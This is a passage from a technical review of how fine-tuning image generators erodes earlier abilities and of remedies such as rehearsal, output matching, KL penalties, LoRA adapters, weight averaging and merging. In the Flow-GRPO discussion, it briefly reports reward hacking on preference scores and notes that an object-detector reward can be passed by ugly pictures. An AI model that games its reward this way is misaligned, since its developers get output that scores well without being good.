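| Aircraft | 23.40 | 19.36 | 21.42 | −58.0 | −48.0 |

On five of the seven collections, the average ended within a point of the starting model's or slightly above it. But on four collections, one class still fell by more than 40 points, probably in part by chance.

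Appearance drift also shrank but didn't disappear. The average Color Drift Index fell from 0.56 to 0.30, compared with 0.11 between two batches from the starting model, and KID fell from 1.41 to 0.27. The model learned the new subjects about as well as before. Twenty-four people compared pictures from two fine-tuned models, one with drift correction and one without, to the starting model's version. They chose the drift-corrected picture as more similar 66 percent of the time. The question was about similarity, so the result doesn't show that they found those pictures better.

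The rehearsed pictures showed only the kind of subject the model was learning, such as other dogs, yet they also protected what it knew about flowers and aircraft. This is encouraging for anyone who can rehearse only a small part of what a model knows. But these models all learned a single subject from about five pictures, and the same penalty may work less well in longer training on thousands of web pages.

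Output matching also protects only the outputs it covers. When Colasurdo and colleagues trained a model on anime, their penalty covered image predictions but not the text predictions that collapsed. To preserve an image model's ability to edit pictures, the penalty would have to include editing requests.

### Penalties in preference tuning

Preference tuning has its own second aim, the KL penalty for departing from the starting model. For flow-matching models, this turns out to be output matching in another form. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues add a little random noise at each sampling step so that the model can explore. The possible results of a step then form a bell curve around the network's prediction. The tuned model and the starting model have curves of the same width with different centres, and the KL divergence between such curves is the squared distance between the centres divided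 by twice the variance. Written in terms of the two predicted velocities, it is

KL = (Δt/2)·(σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ)²·‖v_new − v_old‖²

where Δt is the length of the step and σ sets the amount of added noise. Apart from a factor that depends on the step, this is the same squared difference as in drift correction. The two methods compare the models in different places, though. Drift correction uses rehearsed pictures, while the KL penalty uses latents that the tuned model produces for its training prompts.

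The table compares Liu and colleagues' results with and without the penalty. The last two columns show quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the training task.

| Training | Accuracy on the task (%) | Image quality (DeQA) | Preference score (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 (GenEval), 59 (text) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, penalty | 95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
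| Text on signs, no penalty | 93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs, penalty | 92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The penalty cost almost nothing in final accuracy and prevented most of the damage, even though it applied only to the training prompts.

In one case in *Flow-DPPO*, the penalty also improved the trained skill. FLUX.2-klein-base-9B was trained on several rewards at once, and a moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking on the preference scores. The final GenEval 2 score was higher than without a penalty, and no individual reward was lower.

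### Does training on the model's own samples forget less?

Research on language models suggests that the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning matters too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left the models' older abilities nearly intact, whereas supervised fine-tuning did substantial damage, most of all in mathematics.

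Their explanation is that a task usually has many good answers, and reinforcement learning favours the ones the model already gives. Suppose a model is asked for a bakery's home page. It makes a good page with one large photograph 30 percent of the time, a good page with a grid of cakes 10 percent of the time, and a poor page otherwise. If reinforcement learning rewards every good page equally, the shares become 75 and 25 percent, so each good layout becomes 2.5 times as common. Supervised training on only grid pages makes the grid ten times as common and eliminates the photograph layout. Both models now make only good pages, but the second model's mix of layouts differs much more from the original's.

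The team found that forgetting rose with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small network that sorted digits into odd and even, and 71 percent in the language models. When the team chose, from all the correct labels, those closest to the small network's existing predictions, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the examples matter more than the training algorithm.

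*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in language models, and attributes this mainly to training on the model's own current outputs, not to the KL penalty. It suggests that refreshing those outputs once per pass through the data may be enough. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) studied language models that also read images. Supervised training on a mixture of two answer styles caused far more forgetting than supervised training on model-generated answers in a single style. Variety in the training data therefore did not make up for using answers unlike those the model would normally produce.

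The evidence on image generators is mixed. Flow-GRPO trains the model on its own pictures, yet without the penalty, quality on unrelated prompts fell sharply, so training on its own samples didn't keep the model close to its starting point. This result contradicts the rule that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, but it is compatible with the idea that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from where it started. One possible reason for the drop is that an image reward is easier to exploit than a check on the answer to a mathematics problem, since an ugly picture can pass an object detector's check if it has the right number of giraffes.

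Jiang and colleagues provide the nearest test of supervised learning on a model's own samples. Their method, D-OPSD, resembles one that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed for language models. The model serves as its own teacher, imitating the predictions it makes when it also sees the training picture. Over the latents z₁ to z_K that its sampler produces, training minimises

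L = (1/K) Σ ‖v(z_k, prompt) − v_teacher(z_k, prompt and picture)‖²

Z-Image-Turbo scored 84.8 on DPG-Bench before the anime training described earlier, 84.1 after training with D-OPSD, and 70.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the gap between the two methods comes from the damage that ordinary training does to few-step models. A fairer comparison is with ordinary training of the undistilled Z-Image, which ended at 0.658 on GenEval, while Turbo with D-OPSD ended at 0.717. However, the two began as different models, and Z-Image matched the anime pictures more closely, so it may have forgotten more because it learned more. Even with D-OPSD, FLUX.2-klein fell from 0.816 to 0.730 on GenEval.

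D-OPSD depends on a capable teacher, so training fails if the model can't reproduce a subject even when given its picture. Before training, a web-design team could give its starting model an image of a dense page and check whether it can generate a similar one.

*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on FLUX-dev, but measured variety instead of forgetting. The supervised version trained on the highest-scoring picture in each group the model made, and 73.0 percent of the faces in its pictures were distinct. Reinforcement learning with a reward for differences within the group reached 98.6 percent, in 13 hours instead of 33. Both versions used the model's own samples, so training on those samples doesn't by itself ensure variety.

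None of these image experiments settles the question for domain training. Settling it would require training separate copies of one undistilled model, one with each method, until they draw web pages equally well, and then testing both on everything else.

### How developers balance their data

Developers of generalist models face a milder form of the same problem when they fine-tune on a small set of excellent pictures. *Z-Image* (2025) says this stage deliberately narrows the model towards consistent, high-quality output, and warns that the model may forget rare concepts as common ones dominate. The developers therefore set a target share for each concept. They use a text search to estimate how rare each training example is, then sample rare entities and artistic styles more often and common ones less often.

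An example's weight is its concept's target share divided by that concept's actual share. If portraits make up 90 percent of the pictures and maps 1 percent, and the target for each is 10 percent, then the program uses each map 90 times as often as each portrait. This keeps maps in the training but repeats the same few, which the model may memorise. A web-design team could balance its pages in a similar way, so that pages for museums and machine-tool makers appear as often as pages for restaurants.

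Later reports describe similar methods. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) says its developers kept their balance of categories during fine-tuning to avoid overfitting to one domain and to preserve rare abilities. They then trained a separate teacher model for each specialist domain and had a single model learn from all the teachers, using samples it generated itself. A design team might adapt this with two teachers, a design specialist for web pages and the starting model for everything else.

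*WeLM-Image* (2026) changes the proportions of its training data from stage to stage and adjusts them when evaluations reveal weaknesses. It also uses a knowledge graph to find examples of rare subjects. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) comes closest to design training. Its developers continued training on a narrower range of data, then fine-tuned on thousands of annotated examples chosen for two skills, one of which was complex text with dense layouts. They say the model kept its core coverage of subjects when they narrowed the data.

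These descriptions show that balancing is common practice, but not how much it helps. The *Z-Image* account of fine-tuning gives no proportions and no comparison with an unbalanced version. There is also no standard value of m for a team to copy. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that rehearsal in language models is sensitive to the mixing ratio. A team could compare shares of old material of, say, 10, 30 and 50 percent, keeping the number of web pages the same in each run.

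### What the protection costs

Rehearsal doubles the computation if every web page in training comes with one general picture. Output matching also needs a prediction from the starting model for each general picture. By the usual estimate, learning from a picture takes about three times as much computation as making one prediction. Counting one prediction as one unit, output matching therefore raises the total from 3 units per web page to 7. If the team trains an adapter, output matching needn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because switching the adapter off restores the starting model. D-OPSD needs about four times the computation of ordinary training per step. In the anime experiment, it took 1,918 GPU hours instead of 1,066.

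In *RAFT*, Li and colleagues warn that training a new model to imitate the original can also limit what it learns about its domain. They reduce this problem by showing the original model the correct answer before it guides the new one. Across three language models and five domains, their method scored 23.2 percent higher than ordinary fine-tuning on domain accuracy, and 18.2 and 10.2 percent higher on two general tests. It recovered only part of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost on those general tests.

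Suitable general pictures may be hard to get. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes billions of training pictures covering nature, people, design and specially rendered text, but a team that downloads the weights doesn't get those pictures. Public collections have their own look. Fine-T2I, for example, was filtered to keep the pictures that an aesthetic scorer rated highest. Outside photographs can also do harm, as in the DreamBooth experiment that produced purple tints.

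The starting model can generate the rehearsal pictures itself, but they will reproduce its faults. The Qwen Team excluded pictures made by other AI models from its training data because they can contain artifacts, distorted text and biases. Training a model on its own pictures would not introduce new faults, but it would treat the existing ones as correct. Pictures generated with guidance on are also likely to be less varied than what the model learned from its original data.

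Output matching on real photographs avoids the second problem but not the first. If the starting model draws hands with six fingers, the penalty discourages any change that would correct them. It would also discourage useful side effects, such as the better sketches and cartoons that Dai and colleagues got from fine-tuning on a few attractive photographs. A team can limit this by matching the starting model only on subjects it draws well and rehearsing good real pictures of the others.

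## Does limiting or merging weight changes prevent the loss?

Rehearsal and output matching use general pictures, so how well they protect the model depends partly on which pictures a team chooses. Other methods act on the weights directly. A team can train fewer weights, restrict how they change, or blend the fine-tuned weights with the original ones afterwards.

### How an adapter limits the change

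A layer of the denoising network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the layer turns 3,072 numbers into 3,072 others, the matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. LoRA leaves this matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + s·B·A

B has 3,072 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 3,072 columns, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter's rank is r. At rank 16, A and B have 49,152 weights each, so training adjusts 98,304 weights, about 1 percent of the number in the original matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

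Although the adapter has only 1 percent as many parameters as the weight matrix, it can alter all 9.4 million weights, because the product B·A is a full-size matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the change has, but not how large it is. A rank-16 adapter responds only to the part of the input that lies along 16 directions. If nearly every prompt has some component along one of them, nearly every picture can change.

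In the model with two weights, too, which weights change matters more than how many values are trained. The weights start at (0, 1), and training both on the web page moves them to (1, 2), which doubles the photo's output. An adapter that adds a single trainable number to both weights also ends at (1, 2), so halving the number of trainable values doesn't protect the photo's output. Training only the first weight gives (2, 1) and leaves that output unchanged, while training only the second gives (0, 3) and triples it.

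*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. The analysis suggests that forgetting begins fairly abruptly once the adapter's change passes a certain size, and that there is a similar threshold for the number of layers.

### Do adapters forget less than full fine-tuning?

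The best-known evidence comes from language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 percent of a set of programming problems and scored 54.5 percent on general tests. The model trained with a rank-256 adapter solved 22.4 percent and scored 61.7 percent. Models with higher-rank adapters learned more but also forgot more, and in mathematics, the rank-256 model forgot nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one. Adapters also tended to preserve more variety in the models' solutions to the same programming problem.

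These results leave open whether adapters forget less only because they learn less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared language models that fitted the new task equally well and found that those trained with LoRA usually forgot less. But at high learning rates, they forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) challenges the general rule. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and saved checkpoints. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama. They could reproduce the earlier finding by picking only the learning rate that was best for the new task. Lowering the rate made full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, much as LoRA does.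 Full fine-tuning's advantage depended on using the same optimizer as in pretraining, and a team that downloads a model may not know which one that was.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA adapters also caused a substantial drop in earlier abilities. Penalizing changes to the adapter weights that mattered most for those abilities recovered about 4 percentage points. This method needs sample data to estimate which weights matter, and broader samples led to less forgetting, so, like rehearsal, it is limited by how broad its data is.

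There is less evidence on image models. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports trying both LoRA and full fine-tuning on FLUX.1 [dev]. Full fine-tuning was very sensitive to the learning rate, and when the rate was too high, the pictures came out blurry or looked like oil paintings. The paper describes LoRA as more robust but gives no measurements of forgetting.

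Li and colleagues compared adapter types on FLUX.2-klein-base-4B by teaching the model one particular cat. One adapter, PiSSA, begins training from the strongest components of the original weights. It changed unrelated pictures more than plain LoRA did in all 12 matched pairs of runs. DoRA matched the cat slightly better than LoRA at every size, but it also changed unrelated pictures more. LoRA is therefore a reasonable default, although the comparison left out full fine-tuning, and no adapter has been proven better than carefully tuned full fine-tuning for image models.

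### Training only some weights, or only rotating them

Custom Diffusion trains only two sets of matrices in the cross-attention layers. SVDiff splits each weight matrix into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength (its singular value), and trains only the strengths. For a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix, that is 3,072 numbers, or 0.03 percent of the number of weights. BOFT multiplies each matrix by a trained rotation, which preserves lengths and angles and is intended to preserve knowledge too.

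Laria and colleagues tested all three on their ten subjects. Accuracy in the table is averaged over their seven photo collections. Colour drift is the Color Drift Index, and the last column is an automatic score for likeness to the new subject.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Colour drift | KID | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | – |
| DreamBooth | 58.1 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
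| Custom Diffusion | 59.0 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| SVDiff | 58.8 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| BOFT | 57.9 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| DreamBooth with drift correction | 61.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| SVDiff with drift correction | 60.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| BOFT with drift correction | 59.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

None of the three prevented the loss. SVDiff caused the most colour drift even though it trains very few parameters. It also learned the new subjects best, which may partly explain the drift. Adding drift correction, the output-matching penalty, raised accuracy by more than the gap between the best and worst of the four methods, and cut colour drift by at least 40 percent in every case.

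Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rotations on their newer model. They taught it 28 objects with LoRA and with OFT, the method BOFT builds on, using four adapter sizes for each. Drift is how much the pictures change for unrelated prompts, such as an astronaut riding a horse.

| | Likeness to the object | Drift | Match to unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.9–73.9 | 10.7–16.1 | 24.6–26.0 |
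| OFT | 73.4–74.1 | 17.3–44.9 | 11.7–24.0 |

The two largest OFT adapters roughly halved how well pictures matched prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning. OFT's rotations offer no clear benefit, partly because ordinary adapters hardly disturb the geometry that OFT is designed to protect. By the team's measure, that geometry changed by less than 0.01 percent with every adapter type.

A different test on the same models favoured OFT. The team added noise to ordinary photographs and measured the error in the model's predictions, which was lower with OFT at three of the four sizes. At the largest size, the errors were similar (0.989 with OFT, 1.016 with LoRA), but the pictures the OFT model generated had drifted nearly three times as far as the LoRA model's. This is probably because small shifts in the predictions build up over the 20 sampling steps.

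The SDXL lettering experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues showed that choosing the right layers can work better than restricting every layer. But page layout may depend on many more layers than lettering does, and a web-design team would have to find them in its own model.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A team can also fine-tune the model in the usual way and then mix the result with the starting model:

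θ = (1 − α)·θ(start) + α·θ(tuned)

The mix is the starting model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. In the model with two weights, α = 0.5 gives (0.5, 1.5), the midpoint between (0, 1) and (1, 2). The web page's output is then 2, halfway from 1 to the correct 3, and the photo's is 1.5 instead of 2. The mix therefore keeps half the domain gain and half the drift.

The mix lowers the web page's squared error from 4 to 1, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. It also avoids three quarters of the damage to the photo, whose squared error is 0.25 instead of 1. Large networks can do better than this because their outputs don't change linearly with the weights. If web pages improve quickly at first and portraits break down only near the end, a mix can keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss. The opposite can also happen, so a team has to test the mix.

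The method, WiSE-FT, comes from image classification. According to *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning* (2023), its inventors found that mixing helped classifiers both inside and outside the training domain. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) applied it to a model that searches for fashion products and tested ten values of α. It chose the best value on the same benchmarks it used to compare the models, so the result may be slightly inflated.

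Researchers have tested this less on image generators. *Steering Guidance for Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) mixed the original and fine-tuned weights of models including Stable Diffusion and SANA to control how strongly the mixed model was adapted to a new subject. But it used the mixed model only for the prediction that guidance subtracts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a mixed model generates images on its own.

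Averaging the original and adapted weights needs no new files if the changes are stored in an adapter. Running the adapter at half strength gives W₀ + 0.5·s·B·A, the midpoint between the two. A web-design team can therefore generate test pages and portraits at several strengths and look for one where the pages are still good and portrait quality has recovered.

### Merging several fine-tuned versions

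*Diffusion Soup* (Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned nine copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, each on one domain, such as animals, food or vehicles, then averaged their weights. TIFA measures how well pictures follow their prompts, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

| Model | TIFA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.5 | 0.30 |
| Nine specialists | 85.0–86.0 | 0.28–0.42 |
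| One model trained on all nine domains | 85.5 | 0.34 |
| Average of all nine specialists | 86.2 | 0.45 |
| Average of selected specialists | 86.5 | 0.44 |

Both averages beat the starting model, every specialist and the model trained on all the data together. For small changes from a shared starting point, a network's prediction varies almost linearly with its weights. If Δᵢ is the change in specialist i and kᵢ its share of the average, then

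v(θ(start) + Σ kᵢ·Δᵢ) ≈ Σ kᵢ·v(θ(start) + Δᵢ)

The merged model therefore behaves roughly as if the sampler averaged the specialists' separate predictions. Biggs and colleagues show that, in theory, an equal average of the specialists' weights samples from the geometric mean of their distributions, which suppresses behaviors that only one specialist has. Suppose one of two specialists turns 20 percent of portraits into page layouts and the other only 0.1 percent. A single model trained on both sets of pictures would do this to about 10 percent of portraits, compared with about 1.6 percent under the geometric mean.

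Merging may also dilute what each specialist learned, because an equal average of nine shrinks each specialist's change to a ninth of its original size. The table gives only overall scores, which don't show whether the merged model drew food as well as the food specialist did. A web-design team wants to keep one speciality at nearly full strength, which is harder.

Developers also merge models to balance a generalist model, as Krea did with Krea 2. *Z-Image* describes fine-tuning several versions of one model, each leaning towards a strength such as following instructions or making attractive pictures, then taking a weighted average of their weights. It reports that the merged model was more stable across varied prompts than any single version, but gives no figures.

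Averaging separately trained adapters can give poor results. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025), a mixture of ordinary LoRA adapters reached only 39 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for adapters trained on a schedule that makes them easier to merge. Averaging the B and A matrices separately can make the results worse. Suppose, with single numbers in place of matrices, that one adapter has B = 1 and A = 2 and another has B = −1 and A = −2. Both make the same change, B·A = 2, but averaging B and A separately gives 0 × 0 = 0. Averaging the products instead keeps the change at 2.

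### Repairing a model after training

If a model has already lost abilities, a team can try to restore them without repeating the fine-tuning. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on language models. They leave the fine-tuned weights frozen and add a small side network that corrects the model's final internal state h:

h(repaired) = h + λ·h(side)

A gate sets λ between 0 and 1 according to the prompt. Training pushes λ towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for prompts in the model's special domain, where the correction isn't wanted. A second network compares how the original and fine-tuned models respond to 150 general prompts, then generates the side network's weights. This second network can therefore repair a model fine-tuned for a domain it hasn't encountered, without further training.

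LoRA adapters caused the damage. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to classify short voice-assistant requests, its score on a mathematics test fell from 39.3 to 0, and the repair raised it to 35.8. Across three unfamiliar domains and two language models, repaired models kept an average of 93.4 percent of the starting models' general score and 99.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' domain score.

The results behind that average were uneven. Some multiple-choice scores rose above the starting model's, probably because the side networks had trained on labelled general questions. On one programming test, the repaired voice-assistant model scored 36.0, still well below the original 56.1. When the team kept the correction on for every prompt, general scores rose but domain scores fell, so the gate was needed to protect domain performance.

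Li and colleagues tested a simpler repair on versions of an image model that had learned the cat. They restored the strongest components of each weight matrix to their original directions. Drift fell with all six adapter types, but the loss of likeness to the cat varied greatly. With OFT, drift fell by 31 points with no clear loss of likeness. With LoRA, drift fell by 7 points and likeness fell by 12. The strongest components evidently held some of what the LoRA model had learned, so restoring them also undid part of the training.

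### Is the loss harmless if the original model is still available?

The loss arguably doesn't matter much, because a design model doesn't need to be able to paint a fisherman. Fine-tuning a copy doesn't erase the original, and setting an adapter's strength to zero restores the original weights, W₀, exactly. A company can send requests for web pages to the adapted model and requests for portraits to the original. A second full copy of a 12-billion-parameter model takes 24 gigabytes, but an adapter with 1 percent as many weights takes only about a quarter of a gigabyte.

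The argument holds when each request clearly needs one ability or the other, and when whoever runs the model can turn the adapter on and off and knows when to do so. A team that hasn't noticed that fine-tuning hurt the model's ability to draw medieval maps won't turn off the adapter for those requests.

A publisher can remove the switch by adding B·A to the original weights and releasing only the sum. Anyone who has the starting model can subtract it to recover the change, apart from rounding errors. Users can't do this if they don't know which model was the starting point, as with Ming-Image-0.2-Design. Other people may then fine-tune the merged version and pass on its losses.

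Drift can add up when adapters are combined. A studio might need one adapter for page layout and another for a client's illustration style, so it couldn't switch either off. In the model with two weights, two adapters that each add (1, 1) raise the photo's output from 1 to 3, twice the drift of one. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), simply merging four adapters into the language model Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on a programming test from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. The model also lost about 10 points on school mathematics, but its score on harder problems hardly changed. Gentler merging methods, such as adding the changes at half strength, avoided most of the damage.

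In image models, too, merging adapters for different people can mix up their identities and let one adapter's style bleed into another's subject, according to *LILAC* (2026). Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the adapters' weight changes orthogonal, so that they act along separate directions. According to *SeqLoRA* (2026), this restricts what each adapter can learn and can make its images look less like their subject.

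The benefit of orthogonality is also in doubt. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) merged 30 DreamBooth adapters in every possible pair and generated 1,740 images. Enforcing orthogonality made little visible difference to the images' content and lowered their quality. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so changes that are separate within one layer may still interfere in the final image.

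The argument is weakest when a single picture needs both abilities. A law firm's home page, for example, needs the adapter for its layout and the original model for the lawyer's face. Sending the whole prompt to either model gives up one of these abilities. A gate like HyperRepair's has the same limitation because it chooses one strength for the entire prompt. Running the adapter at half strength may help, but it could also leave both the layout and the face mediocre.

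*LILAC* avoids interference by generating subjects in separate passes, with only one adapter active in each. A web-design team could adapt this by drawing the page with the web-design adapter on, then redrawing the portrait with it off. The second pass would have to match the page's light and colours and leave the surrounding text unchanged. *LILAC* combines subjects such as people, so its results don't show whether the method would work for web pages.
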